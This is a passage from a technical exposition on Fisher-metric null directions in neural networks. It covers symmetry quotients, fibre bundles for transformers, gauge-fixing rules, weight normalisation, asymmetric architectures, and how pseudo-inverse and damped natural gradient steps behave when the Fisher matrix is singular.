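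The orbit has only 3 dimensions because the matrix M = diag(1, c) leaves this setting unchanged for every nonzero c. The action is therefore not free, and one of the four symmetry directions is lost. The remaining three are the opposite changes in the first columns, adding a multiple of α to the second column of A, and adding a multiple of β to the second column of B.

The other four null directions change the second columns in ways the symmetry cannot produce. As long as B's second column is zero, A's can be anything without changing C, so the fibre of C extends beyond the orbit. Changing only B's second column also leaves C the same. If both columns change, C gains their product. This term is second-order, so the combined direction is still null, even though C changes along a straight line in that direction.

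If A has rank 2 and B has rank 1, with the same C, the action is free, the orbit has dimension 4, and the null space has dimension 5. For a general C of rank r, Varadarajan and colleagues find that the derivative has rank r(2d − r) when both factors have rank r. For d = 3 and r = 1, this rank is 5, so the null space has dimension 12 − 5 = 7. We therefore cannot build a single smooth quotient that includes both the rank-2 and the rank-1 products.

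### The transformer as a fibre bundle

Wang and Wang apply the same construction to whole transformers. Their group is the attention group from earlier, which consists of invertible mixings within each head and permutations of the heads. This group acts freely and properly on what they call a generic regular set, so the parameter space there is a fibre bundle whose fibres are the orbits. Locally, it looks like the product of the quotient and one copy of the group.

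The regular set requires full column rank and head-wise attention controllability, as in the companion paper. Full rank is needed because, as in the ABᵀ example, rank-deficient query and key matrices could share a mixing that changes neither. Swapping two identical heads also leaves the weights unchanged, which breaks freeness, so the regular set must exclude identical heads too.

Wang and Wang use Euclidean perpendicularity to choose the horizontal directions. This gives an Ehresmann connection, a smooth choice of horizontal directions that need not be invariant. In their account, the natural gradient is the horizontal vector that represents the gradient under the quotient's Fisher metric. The attention group does not change the feed-forward weights, so their gradients are entirely horizontal.

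They also report that the connection generically has nonzero curvature. As a result, the weights may end up somewhere else when we take the function around a closed loop by horizontal steps. The product of 3×2 factors is already large enough to show this. A path is horizontal in the Euclidean sense when AᵀȦ = ḂᵀB. Start with orthonormal columns in both A and B, and proceed in two stages:

1. Hold B fixed, and move the plane spanned by A's columns so that the line perpendicular to it traces the edge of one eighth of a sphere. Never turn the columns within the plane. When the plane returns, the columns have turned by 90°, just as an arrow does when someone carries it around an eighth of a globe without twisting it.
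2. The product C now contains that 90° turn. To remove it horizontally, turn A back by 45° and turn B forward by 45°.

C is back where it started, but the columns of both factors have rotated by 45°, so the network computes the original function with different weights. This rotation is called the holonomy of the loop, and Wang and Wang propose measuring it on small loops as a diagnostic for training. The a·w model has no holonomy because its quotient is one-dimensional and every loop in it retraces its path.

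This curvature belongs to the choice of horizontal directions, not to the Fisher metric. In *Curvature Meets Bispectrum*, Wang and Wang (2026) study the curvature of the Fisher metric on the attention quotient and relate it to the bispectrum, an algebraic quantity useful for testing whether two sets of weights are equivalent. They prove that, in a linearised version of the model, the curvature gives a lower bound on the bispectrum's energy. The bound held in 98.9% of their tests, on models with 4 to 24 heads.

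For GPT-2 small, the Fisher metric that descends to this quotient is still not positive definite, because the attention group does not cover the null directions that come from biases and layer norms. Removing those too would require a larger group. Wang and Wang's construction removes the degeneracy along the symmetries it includes, which does not guarantee that the whole model's Fisher metric becomes invertible.

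*Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) proposes rewriting the transformer's computations in quantities that the symmetries leave unchanged, as an alternative to the bundle. There would then be no orbits to divide by.

### What permutations do

Permuting units produces copies of a parameter setting but no null directions, so dividing by permutations merges the copies without changing the quotient's dimension. If a layer has m units and no two are equivalent, m! points in the quotient by rescalings merge into one. The metric near each point stays the same, and the total volume falls by a factor of m!.

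Distances between far-apart points can also shrink, because a path can now end at whichever copy of its endpoint is nearest. The sign flip (a, w) → (−a, −w) in the a·w model is an example. Before we identify points related by the flip, a path from (1, 1) to (−2, −2) has to lower the slope from 1 to 0 and then raise it to 4, a distance of 5. Counting (−2, −2) and (2, 2) as the same point reduces the distance to 3.

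Permutations cause problems at settings they leave fixed. For example, in the network f(x) = tanh(u₁x) + tanh(u₂x), swapping the two units reflects the (u₁, u₂) plane in the line u₁ = u₂. The quotient is a half-plane whose edge consists of the settings with identical units. A straight path that crosses this line in the original plane becomes a path in the quotient that reaches the edge and turns back. Away from the edge, the half-plane is as smooth as the original plane.

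In the quadratic network, a 90° rotation exchanges the two units of the earlier example, up to a sign that the squaring removes. The exchanged copy therefore lies on the same continuous curve of equivalent settings as the original, so the permutation is not isolated. In general, whether reordering units produces separate copies depends on the network's other symmetries.

### Null directions that belong to the sample

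Dividing by parameter symmetries cannot remove directions that are null only on a particular sample, because moving along them changes the function, but only at inputs outside the sample.

For the ReLU classifier with 79,510 parameters and 1,000 images, dividing by all 201 known symmetry directions removes less than 0.3% of the null directions and leaves at least 70,309.

The quadratic network provides an example of such a direction. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, the squared length of dQ is the average of (xₖᵀdQ xₖ)², so it is zero whenever xₖᵀdQ xₖ = 0 for every k. If each example has two inputs and the only example is (1, 0), the squared length depends only on the change in the top left entry of Q, and the other two free entries can change without affecting it. Dong and Cheng trained a network of this kind on fewer examples than the d(d + 1)/2 free entries of Q. Different random initialisations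 led to different matrices, all of which fitted the data almost exactly.

Their theorem on the quotient metric does not cover that experiment. It requires the null space on the sample to contain only symmetry directions, which is impossible when the sample has fewer outputs than the quotient has dimensions. For a single-output ReLU network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and no biases, the quotient by rescalings has 78,400 dimensions, so the theorem can apply only if the sample has at least that many examples.

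One approach builds the quotient from the null directions themselves, without specifying a group. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I. Theoretical foundations* merges all points at distance zero from each other and proves that, under its assumptions on the maps between layers, the result is a smooth manifold. It does this mainly for a network's inputs, but also for the first layer's weights at a fixed input. Cheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistically Meaningful Geometry (SMG) Beyond the Euclidean Paradigm*, likewise define vertical directions as those with zero Fisher variance. Where the rank of F is constant, this approach always gives a positive definite metric, because it removes every null direction.

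In a quotient by all null directions, the points no longer stand for functions. On the single example (1, 0), the networks x₁² and x₁² + 5x₂² are the same point, and adding the example (0, 1) separates them. This quotient has an ordinary metric, but we have to rebuild it for each new dataset. Using only parameter symmetries gives a quotient that doesn't depend on the data, though its metric may be degenerate.

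## Can a different choice of coordinates remove the null directions?

An invertible change of coordinates cannot remove a null direction. Suppose new parameters η determine the weights through θ = φ(η), and let J now be the matrix of derivatives of θ with respect to η. A small step dη moves the weights by J dη, so the Fisher matrix in the new coordinates is

JᵀFJ.

When J is invertible, v is a null direction of F exactly when J⁻¹v is a null direction of JᵀFJ, so the two matrices have the same rank.

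New coordinates can, however, separate the parameters that affect the function from those that don't. In the a·w model with positive weights, we can use the slope s = aw and the ratio t = a/w. The Fisher matrix becomes diag(1, 0), and the model can still represent the same functions if we drop t. *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* (Terin, 2026) uses similar coordinates for a ReLU unit, log n₁ + log n₂ and log n₁ − log n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the unit's incoming and outgoing weight vectors. Rescaling the unit changes only the difference.

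Gauge fixing chooses one setting from each orbit by a rule, such as t = 1. If the rule leaves r free parameters, J has r columns, and JᵀFJ is invertible if and only if every nonzero step in those parameters moves the weights in a non-null direction. So r can be at most the rank of F, and no nonzero step in those parameters can move the weights along an orbit.

### Three rules for the a·w model

A rule for the a·w model restricts the settings to a curve (a(r), w(r)). If p(r) = a(r)w(r) is the model's slope at each point on the curve, the Fisher metric along the curve is p′(r)²dr². A good rule therefore keeps p′ nonzero everywhere and gives every slope exactly once.

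| Rule | Slope | Fisher metric | Slopes covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 | a | da² | all, once each |
| w has length 1, so w = ±1 | ±a | da² | all, twice each |
| a = w = s | s² | 4s²ds² | zero once, positive slopes twice, no negative slopes |

Setting w = 1 works well here. It excludes settings with w = 0, which can't be rescaled to w = 1, but those all compute the zero function, which a = 0 also computes. With two inputs, f = a(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), setting w₁ = 1 excludes every function that depends on x₂ but not on x₁. Functions that depend on x₁ only slightly compared with x₂ need a very large w₂. For example, 0.001x₁ + x₂ requires w₂ = 1,000.

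Requiring w to have unit length keeps those functions but represents each one twice, because (a, w) and (−a, −w) give the same function. With two or more inputs, null directions also remain at a = 0, where changing w has no effect, just as changing the angle has no effect at the origin in polar coordinates.

The balanced rule a = w = s covers only slopes u = s² ≥ 0, and its metric 4s²ds² is zero at s = 0. The metric on slopes is du² everywhere, including at the zero function, so this singularity comes from the rule. Moving away from the origin along the line a = w changes the slope only at second order. Adding the line a = −w covers the negative slopes but doesn't remove the singularity at the origin. Weight decay still favours balanced settings, because a² + w² is smallest for a given product when the two weights have equal size.

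### Softmax and ReLU networks

In a softmax classifier, we can subtract the last class's weights and bias from those of every class, so that the last logit is always zero. This removes all h + 1 shift directions everywhere, because each orbit contains exactly one such setting. On the other m − 1 logits, the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ has determinant p₁p₂⋯pₘ, which is positive because softmax never outputs an exact zero. However, weight decay now pulls every other class towards the last one, so the choice of reference class affects training. Requiring the class weights to sum to zero removes the same directions without singling out a class.

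For a ReLU unit, we can divide the incoming weights and bias by the length of the incoming weight vector, and multiply the outgoing weights by the same length. If we start at the first layer and work forwards, this removes one null direction per hidden unit. It leaves no second copy, because a ReLU unit can absorb only positive factors. The rule fails for units whose incoming weights are all zero. It also puts each unit's incoming weights on a sphere, which an ordinary gradient step leaves. The average of two such networks generally lies off the sphere too, which is why Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, consider constrained networks a poor tool for studying interpolation.

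Terin balances the two lengths instead, multiplying the incoming weights by √(n₂/n₁) and dividing the outgoing weights by the same factor. Both lengths become √(n₁n₂), and the setting (10, 0.1) of the a·w model becomes (1, 1). Pal and Rai define a family of rules that runs from unit incoming weights through balanced weights to unit outgoing weights. Every rule in the family requires nonzero incoming and outgoing weights. In a deep network, a unit's outgoing weights are also incoming weights of the next layer. Balancing one layer therefore disturbs its neighbours, so Pal and Rai find the balanced setting by iteration. As with the a = w rule, a unit's contribution near zero grows with the square of the common length, so when the unit contributes nothing, even the direction that would switch it on is null.

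Terin adds a penalty to the loss that encourages balance without imposing it exactly. The penalty is λ times the average of (log n₁ − log n₂)² over the units. Like weight decay, it changes the loss along the orbits but leaves every null direction in place. In a small regression task with 20 hidden units, the validation error was 0.5156 with λ = 0.05 and 0.5169 without the penalty, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. With λ = 0.5, the error rose to 0.63. At a learning rate of 0.02, training was unstable without the penalty and stable with λ = 0.2, but the stable runs had higher errors than unpenalised training at lower learning rates.

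### Matrix factors: when one rule is not enough

For a product C = ABᵀ with d×k factors of rank k, we can use the symmetry to turn the top k rows of A into the identity matrix. This removes all k² symmetry directions and leaves 2dk − k² free entries. It fails when the top k×k block of A is singular. With d = 3 and k = 2, that happens whenever the plane spanned by A's columns contains the third axis. We could then use two other rows, but those fail for other planes.

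No continuous rule works for every C of rank k when k is smaller than d. When k = 1, for example, C can be uuᵀ, where u is a unit vector in the plane. The rule must then give a nonzero vector A along the line through u. As u turns through 180°, A turns with it and ends up pointing the opposite way. But u and −u give the same C, so the rule should return the original A. For larger k, the same argument works if one direction turns and the other k − 1 stay fixed.

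There is no obstruction when k = d, because we can always set A = I and B = Cᵀ. A single rule also works for softmax shifts and positive rescalings, since a positive factor cannot become negative around a loop. For matrix factors with k < d, we have to combine local rules, each valid on part of the quotient.

One popular rule uses the singular value decomposition C = UΣVᵀ, where Σ is diagonal and U and V have orthonormal columns. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* suggests UΣ^½ and Σ^½Vᵀ as factors for the value–output part of an attention head. The sign of each pair of singular vectors is arbitrary, and if two singular values are equal, we can also rotate their vectors freely. The rule is unstable near a matrix with equal singular values, because a small change in C can change the factors a lot. For example, the singular vectors of diag(1 + ε, 1 − ε) lie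 along the axes, while those of the matrix with 1 on the diagonal and ε off it lie at 45° to the axes, however small ε is.

In *Inversion-Free Natural Gradient Descent on Riemannian Manifolds*, Draca, Matsubara and Tran (2026) define the Fisher metric on the tangent space at the current point, take a step there, and map the result back to the curved space of models, instead of using a global rule. For low-rank matrices they use the manifold of matrices of one fixed rank, and for models that depend only on a subspace they use the Grassmann manifold, whose points are subspaces. They note that removing redundancies this way can make the Fisher matrix smaller and better conditioned. They test the method on logistic regression with a low-rank coefficient matrix, among other cases. A fixed-rank manifold excludes matrices of lower rank, so this approach doesn't help at points where the rank drops.

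### Using the products as parameters

We could also train C directly instead of its factors. In GPT-2 small, the query and key matrices of one head have 98,304 entries, and their quotient has 94,208 dimensions. Their product C is a 768×768 matrix with 589,824 entries, six times as many as the factors, and its rank must be at most 64. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* describes two ways to enforce this constraint. One is to update C freely and then keep only its 64 largest singular values, which requires a decomposition at each update. The other is to write C as a product of two thin matrices, which brings back the full symmetry. Dropping the constraint gives a larger class of models.

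For ReLU networks, the corresponding quantities are path products, the products of the weights along each path from an input to an output. Rescaling a hidden unit multiplies one weight on a path and divides the next, so the product stays the same. A bias-free network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs has 784,000 paths, but the quotient by rescalings has only 79,300 dimensions. The products are therefore heavily constrained. A unit with incoming weights w₁, w₂ and outgoing weights v₁, v₂ has four, which satisfy

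(w₁v₁)(w₂v₂) = (w₁v₂)(w₂v₁).

We can drop w₂v₂ and recover it from the other three, but only if w₁v₁ is not zero. Path products also lose some information about the signs of the weights. For example, ReLU(x) and −ReLU(−x) are different functions, but both have path product 1.

### Reparameterisations that add null directions

Some popular changes of parameters make F more degenerate. Salimans and Kingma (2016), in *Weight Normalization*, write a unit's incoming weights as

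w = g·v/‖v‖,

where the number g sets the length and the vector v sets the direction. This uses d + 1 parameters for d weights, so J has more columns than rows and at least one new null direction. That direction is v itself, because changing the length of v has no effect on w. A ReLU unit then has two null directions, since we can still trade g and the bias against the outgoing weights.

The redundant length still affects training. The gradient is perpendicular to v, so by Pythagoras a gradient step that moves v by a fraction c of its length multiplies the length by √(1 + c²). The gradient is proportional to 1/‖v‖, so a given learning rate turns v through an angle proportional to 1/‖v‖². Salimans and Kingma argue that this makes training robust, because a learning rate that is too high quickly lengthens v, which shrinks later steps. The length grows because the steps are finite. *Optimization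 Theory for ReLU Neural Networks Trained with Normalization Layers* (2020) notes that ‖v‖ stays constant under gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps.

In image classification on CIFAR-10, weight normalisation sped up training considerably but left the test error almost unchanged, at 8.46% with it and 8.43% without. An extra null direction can thus be harmless, or even useful, for ordinary gradient descent, but it makes the Fisher matrix harder to invert.

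*Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) describes batch normalisation as the same reparameterisation with ‖v‖ replaced by √(vᵀSv), where S is the covariance matrix of the unit's inputs. In practice, a learned gain and shift follow the normalisation. A plain ReLU unit has one null direction, but a batch-normalised one then has three: rescaling the incoming weights, changing the bias before the normalisation, and scaling the gain and shift up while scaling the outgoing weights down by the same factor.

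### Networks with fewer symmetries by design

Lim and colleagues change the architecture so that the symmetries never arise. Their W-asymmetric networks freeze a different random subset of each unit's incoming weights at random values. Swapping or rescaling units would require changing their frozen weights, which the architecture does not allow. They prove that permutation symmetries disappear when the frozen weights are zero, but say only that they believe rescaling symmetries disappear too. Their σ-asymmetric networks use a new activation that multiplies each entry of x by the corresponding entry of sigmoid(Rx), where R is a fixed random matrix. Lim and colleagues prove that this activation allows neither permutation nor rescaling symmetries.

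They then averaged the weights of two independently trained networks and measured how far the test loss of the averaged network rose above the mean loss of the two. For a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, the rise was 2.64 for standard networks, 1.49 for σ-asymmetric ones and 0.03 for W-asymmetric ones. Reordering the units of the standard networks to match each other reduced their rise to 0.51. The loss also fell steadily along the straight line from initial to trained weights in all 300 W-asymmetric ResNets, but in only 26% of the standard ones. In tests of Bayesian networks, which learn a distribution over weights, a 16-layer fully connected network reached 55% accuracy in its W-asymmetric form and 14% in standard form, but the two forms of the 20-layer ResNet did equally well on CIFAR-10.

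These experiments provide little evidence about null directions. Averaging two networks fails largely because their units are in different orders, and permutations add no null directions. Lim and colleagues did not measure the Fisher matrix. Symmetry also cannot fully explain the results, because the σ-asymmetric networks have the stronger guarantee but weaker results. Asymmetric networks can take longer to train, and the frozen weights work best when they are much larger than typical initial weights. W-asymmetric networks can still approximate any continuous function if the number of frozen weights per unit grows more slowly than the fourth root of the width, but this is unproven for σ-asymmetric networks.

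*Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam, 2026) breaks the symmetries of attention by adding random, untrained biases to the queries and values, with new biases drawn for each batch. Trainable biases could transform along with the weights, which would restore the symmetries.

A single fixed query bias b would remove only d of the d² query–key null directions in each head, leaving 4,032 of 4,096 when d = 64. The bias adds a term bW_Kᵀx′ᵀ to the scores, and the change W_K → W_KGᵀ preserves this term whenever bG = b. Drawing many different biases during training removes the remaining directions. At inference, however, the model uses only the average bias, so the finished network still has those 4,032 null directions in each head.

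Silverstein and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters and compared the best validation losses from two seeds. The loss of Energy Conserving Descent, an optimiser without friction, fell from 3.93 to 3.35. Their explanation is that a rotational symmetry makes this optimiser conserve angular momentum, which uses up energy in motion along the orbits. The loss also fell for stochastic gradient descent with momentum, from 3.84 to 3.67, and for SOAP, an adaptive method, from 3.49 to 3.33. AdamW's loss rose from 3.38 to 3.53. AdamW adapts the step size of every weight separately, so its updates already depend on the choice of axes. With GELU activations in the feed-forward layers, Energy Conserving Descent improved by only 0.03.

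### Transformers with fewer redundant parameters

van Nierop proposes using the symmetries to set parts of a transformer's weight matrices to the identity, which would save computation without losing any functions. The estimated saving is 1.3% of the parameters for GPT-2, 0.7% for GPT-2 XL and 0.3% for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. The LLaMA figure, 201 million parameters, is too high because it ignores rotary position embeddings. With d query–key directions per head in place of d², the total is about 118 million, or 0.2%. Van Nierop did not train any models this way.

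Karbevski and Mijoski (2025), in *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need*, go further and replace the whole query matrix with the identity in every layer. The symmetries within each head are too small to allow this. Instead, they change the basis of the token vectors so that each vector's new coordinates are its queries, and adjust the other matrices to compensate. This is difficult to do in every layer at once because each layer needs its own basis, but the skip connection around the feed-forward block carries vectors to the next layer unchanged. For networks without normalisation layers, they prove that one layer's query matrix can be removed if it is invertible. All of them can be removed if the feed-forward skip connections are absent or if all layers share the same weights.

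The experiments used ordinary GPT-style models with normalisation and all the skip connections, which the proofs do not cover. Removing the query matrices eliminated 7.1 million of 85 million non-embedding parameters. The query–key symmetry accounts for only a twelfth of those, so the change did more than remove redundancy. The smaller model still matched the original's validation loss of 2.944, while standard models of about the same reduced size reached 2.955 and 2.956. Using the saved parameters to widen the feed-forward layers lowered the loss to 2.929. However, each result comes from a single run, and the models without query matrices used peak learning rates about three times higher than the standard models did, which may explain some of their advantage.

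In addition to using products of weight matrices, *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* suggests computing attention scores from the inner products of token vectors, which do not change when the embedding space is rotated. In its simplest form, this attention layer averages the token vectors and has no value or output matrix, so it is a different model from standard attention. The paper presents it as an idealised prototype and reports no experiments.

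Removing redundancy does not necessarily improve training. *Directions That Don't Drift* found that training with orthonormal query and key matrices raised accuracy on a CIFAR-10 task by 6.8 percentage points over AdamW. In an ablation, the whole gain came from the optimiser's step-size rule and none from the projection that keeps its steps tangent to the constraint. The paper also proves that the gradient has no component along the symmetry directions, so removing them does not change a plain gradient step.

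## How can the natural gradient work when the Fisher matrix has no inverse?

A plain gradient step depends on how we happen to parameterise the model. The natural gradient, which Amari proposed in 1998, corrects for this by measuring the size of a step by how much it changes the predictions. It replaces ∇L, the gradient of the loss, with a vector u that satisfies

Fu = ∇L.

If F is invertible, u = F⁻¹∇L. If F has null directions there is no F⁻¹, but the equation still has solutions as long as ∇L is perpendicular to every null direction. (F is symmetric, so the vectors it can produce are exactly those perpendicular to its null space.)

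This condition usually holds automatically. Suppose L is the average of −log p(y|x,θ) over the training examples, and F averages over the same inputs. If Fv = 0, then ∇log p·v = 0 for every input and every label to which the model gives nonzero probability. The training labels have nonzero probability, so ∇L·v = 0.

In the a·w model, let r be the derivative of the loss with respect to the slope aw. Then ∇L = r(w, a), and since F is the outer product of (w, a) with itself, the two equations in Fu = ∇L reduce to one:

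wu₁ + au₂ = r.

The natural gradient equation has the solutions r(w, a)/(a² + w²) plus any multiple of the null direction (a, −w). The pseudo-inverse F⁺ gives the shortest solution, which has no component along the null direction.

Liang, Poggio and colleagues (2019), in *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks*, write the natural gradient step as the d that minimises

∇L·d + dᵀFd/(2η),

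where η is the learning rate. The first term is the change in the loss to first order, and the second penalises changes in the predictions. Adding a null direction to d changes neither term, so there are many minimisers. If ∇L had a component along a null direction, we could lower the first term without limit at no cost, and there would be no minimiser at all.

Two common practices can break the condition that the gradient has no component along null directions. One is adding a weight penalty. In the a·w model, the penalty (β/2)(a² + w²) has gradient β(a, w). The dot product of this gradient with the null direction (a, −w) is β(a² − w²), which is zero only if the weights have equal size. The other is estimating F on one batch and ∇L on another. If a pixel is blank throughout the first batch but not the second, the gradient can have components along directions that are null for the estimated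 F. The pseudo-inverse discards such components, but other substitutes for F⁻¹ can amplify them.

### What the pseudo-inverse step does to the model

Any two solutions of Fu = ∇L differ by a null direction, so they change the predictions in the same way to first order. Van Oostrum and colleagues prove two theorems about this change in predictions that hold for every generalised inverse, meaning any matrix F⁺ with FF⁺F = F.

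According to the first theorem, mapping the step F⁺∇L from the parameters to the model gives the steepest direction in the surrounding space of distributions, projected onto the directions that the parameters can reach. If the model is smooth at that point and the parameters can reach all of its directions, this projection is the model's natural gradient, even when the parameters are redundant.

According to the second theorem, a smooth, invertible change of parameters does not change the natural gradient's effect on the model. The old and new parameters can move the model in the same directions, so the gradient is projected onto the same space in both cases.

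The pseudo-inverse step in parameter space changes with the choice of coordinates. In one example, the model depends only on x = ξ₁ + ξ₂, and the loss is x². At ξ = (2, 1) the gradient is (6, 6), and the pseudo-inverse gives the step (3, 3). If the step is instead computed in coordinates θ, where ξ₁ = 2θ₁ and ξ₂ = θ₂, and then converted back to ξ, it is (4.8, 1.2). Both steps change x by 6. They differ because the pseudo-inverse picks the shortest solution, and a change in ξ₁ is half as long when measured in θ₁. Ay (2020), in *On the Locality of the Natural Gradient for Deep Learning*, likewise notes that the gradient of an overparametrised model has no unique parameter vector.

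The second theorem requires an invertible map between the two parameterisations. Van Oostrum and colleagues show that without one, the two can give different natural gradient steps. In one of their examples, the parameters cover a surface with a fold, and at the fold they allow movement along only one line. Rotating the parameters' image by 90° before folding gives another parameterisation of the same surface, with a different line at the same point. Each parameterisation projects the natural gradient onto its own line, so the steps differ.

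Another example is the curve (sin 2ξ, sin ξ), which crosses itself at the origin, where the model is singular. It passes through the origin in the direction (2, 1) at ξ = 0 and in the direction (2, −1) at ξ = π. (The paper's worked version mistakenly gives the second value as π/2.) At either value the parameter can follow only one branch, so the step depends on which value we started from.

They also prove that no rule for computing steps can give the same result under every parameterisation, except one that never moves. Their proof replaces each parameter by its cube. In the model w³x, for example, no step from w = 0 changes the function to first order, although changing the slope directly would. However, if the smooth part of the model is a manifold, the functions that cannot be moved in every direction to first order by changing the parameters have zero volume within it.

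### Finite steps depend on the weights

These theorems are about infinitesimal steps. In the a·w model, let s = aw be the slope and μ = a² + w² the nonzero eigenvalue of F. A pseudo-inverse step with learning rate η changes the slope to

(a − ηrw/μ)(w − ηra/μ) = s − ηr + η²r²s/μ².

The term −ηr is the same for all equivalent weights, but the last term depends on μ. Suppose the loss is half the squared distance to a target slope of 3. At slope 1, r = −2, so the −ηr term alone would take a step with η = 1 exactly to the target. The actual step from (1, 1) goes to (2, 2), where the slope is 4. From (10, 0.1), the step reaches a slope of 3.0004. The second step lands closer because nearly all of it goes into w, and the slope is linear in w when a is fixed.

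We can make finite steps from equivalent weights agree by choosing a different solution of Fu = ∇L. Changing both weights by the same percentage gives u = r(1/(2w), 1/(2a)), and the new slope is s − ηr + η²r²/(4s) from all equivalent weights. In the example, the new slope is 4 from both starting points instead of 3, so a step can be invariant without being accurate. Changing only a gives exactly 3, because the slope is linear in a.

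Van Oostrum and colleagues point out that finite natural gradient steps depend on the parameterisation even in models without redundancy. Redundancy also makes them depend on which of the equivalent weight settings we start from.

### Damping

For large networks, people rarely compute a pseudo-inverse. They add a small multiple of the identity to F and use

u = (F + λI)⁻¹∇L.

Damping adds λI to the Fisher matrix F, where λ > 0. All eigenvalues of F + λI are at least λ, so the inverse exists. Damping also limits the step along directions where F has small eigenvalues. Without it, steps in these directions would be too long for the quadratic approximation to be reliable.

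Damping multiplies each component of the natural gradient by μᵢ/(μᵢ + λ), where μᵢ is the corresponding eigenvalue. In the a·w model, the damped step is r(w, a)/(μ + λ), which changes the slope, to first order, by μ/(μ + λ) times the undamped amount. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, but with λ = 1 this factor is 0.667 at the first and 0.990 at the second, so damping breaks the invariance even for infinitesimal steps.

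How much this matters depends on λ. With λ = 0.01, the factors are 0.995 and 0.9999. With λ = 100, they are 0.020 and 0.500, a ratio of 25. As λ grows, the damped step approaches a plain gradient step with learning rate η/λ, and the ratio approaches 50.

The invariance returns if we replace λI with λM, where M transforms like F under the symmetry, as Pal and Rai did for the Laplace approximation. For the a·w model, M can be diagonal with entries 1/a² and 1/w². The factor becomes 2s²/(2s² + λ), which depends only on the slope. But this factor goes to zero as the slope does, so a unit that contributes nothing can't start learning.

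Damping can also amplify a weight penalty. If the penalty is part of L, damping divides its gradient along a null direction by λ alone, because the Fisher matrix's eigenvalue there is zero. Suppose the penalty strength β equals λ, the weights are (10, 0.1), and the model already fits the data. A single step with η = 1 moves the weights almost entirely along the null direction, to about (0.002, 0.2), and the slope falls from 1 to 0.0004. To avoid this, we can leave the penalty out of L and shrink the weights separately after each step.

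### Solving the equation in the space of samples

For N examples with m outputs each, stack the Jacobians into a matrix J with mN rows and one column per parameter, and the residuals (predictions minus targets) into a vector e. With Gaussian outputs, F = JᵀJ/N and ∇L = Jᵀe/N. The damped step is then

(JᵀJ + NλI)⁻¹Jᵀe = Jᵀ(JJᵀ + NλI)⁻¹e.

The two sides agree because (JᵀJ + NλI)Jᵀ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ + NλI). This is a case of the Woodbury identity. Van Oostrum and colleagues describe its damped form as a common substitute when a network has too many parameters to compute a generalised inverse. For other outputs, such as softmax, we first multiply J by a square root of the output Fisher matrix H.

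The right-hand side requires inverting a matrix with mN rows instead of one row per parameter. For the classifier with 79,510 parameters and 1,000 images, this reduces the matrix from 6.3 billion entries to 100 million.

The right-hand side also ensures that the step has no component in null directions. It is Jᵀ times a vector, so if Jv = 0, its dot product with v is zero. This remains true if we solve the inner system only approximately or if the residuals contain errors. Only rounding in the final multiplication can add a null component.

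As λ goes to zero, the step approaches Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹e, provided that J has independent rows, which requires at least as many parameters as outputs on the training set. Its first-order effect on the outputs is

J · Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹e = e,

so subtracting η times the step multiplies every residual by 1 − η. Under plain gradient descent, the residuals instead shrink at rates proportional to the eigenvalues of JJᵀ, and some of these may be tiny.

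The calculation assumes that J barely changes during training, which is approximately true in very wide networks. Zhang, Martens and Grosse used this idea in 2019 to prove that natural gradient descent converges quickly on wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer and squared loss. Their proof requires that J stay close to its initial value and that its rows stay linearly independent. Van Oostrum and colleagues cite this result as support for the idea that invariance makes the natural gradient efficient, but they call the question open. The result is about training error, and driving every residual to zero at the same rate also fits the noise in the labels.

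### The cost of estimating the step

We usually have to estimate F from samples, and weaker damping requires more of them. Bhattacharjee, Campbell and Shome (2026), in *The cost of useful natural gradient updates*, analyse models whose Fisher matrix is the covariance of d known statistics with values between 0 and 1. They assume that we know the gradient exactly. To estimate the damped step with relative error ε, it is enough to take on the order of

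d/(λε²)

samples, up to a factor logarithmic in d, when λ is small compared with d. In the worst case, no method can do better than this order.

In the worst case, all d statistics are equal, and are 1 with a small probability p and 0 otherwise. Then F has a single nonzero eigenvalue, about dp. If p is about λ/d, this eigenvalue is close to λ, so the damped step depends strongly on p. Estimating p to relative error ε takes about 1/(pε²) samples, which is about d/(λε²) for this p.

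Stronger damping therefore requires fewer samples but biases the step, which slows learning in exactly the directions that the natural gradient should speed up. To keep at least 90% of the natural gradient along a direction with eigenvalue μ, λ can be at most μ/9, and the sampling bound becomes 9d/(με²). This trade-off doesn't arise along an exact null direction, because the right step there is zero for any λ.

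Bhattacharjee and colleagues also show that a step in the correct direction can be too long. A common rule chooses the step length by setting the quadratic approximation of the KL divergence equal to a fixed budget. They construct a distribution on the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 in which the three highest values have probabilities of about one in a billion. Increasing the parameter by t multiplies the weight of the value 3 by e³ᵗ, so this value barely affects F at the start but soon dominates the KL divergence as t grows. With a budget of 0.1, the largest allowed step is about 6, but the quadratic rule gives a step of about 2,900, which has a KL divergence of about 8,600.

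Their experiments on ordinary classifiers are less extreme. They adjusted the last layer of an image classifier and a text classifier along a known direction, and stopped when the KL divergence on 16,384 sampled inputs reached a budget of 0.01. A step counted as successful if its true KL divergence stayed within the budget and it achieved at least 75% of the best possible gain. About half of the steps succeeded, because the limit estimated from the sample is beyond the true limit about half the time. Stopping at 90% of the budget raised the success rate to 99.5% for images and 93.8% for text.

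The quadratic rule doesn't limit the step length along a null direction, because the quadratic approximation is zero there even when a long straight step changes the function. A method whose steps include null components therefore can't rely on F to keep those components short.

### How null components get into a step

The loss of every example is constant along a symmetry orbit, so the gradient from any batch is perpendicular to the orbit, and sampling batches does not by itself push the weights along it. Rounding errors, noise added to protect privacy and measurement noise affect each coordinate separately, so they are not perpendicular to the orbit. Damping divides the null part of such noise by λ, which amplifies it greatly when λ is small. With λ = 0.001, η = 0.01 and independent noise of size 0.001 per step along a null direction, the weights move by 0.01 at each step and typically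 drift a distance of about 1 in 10,000 steps.

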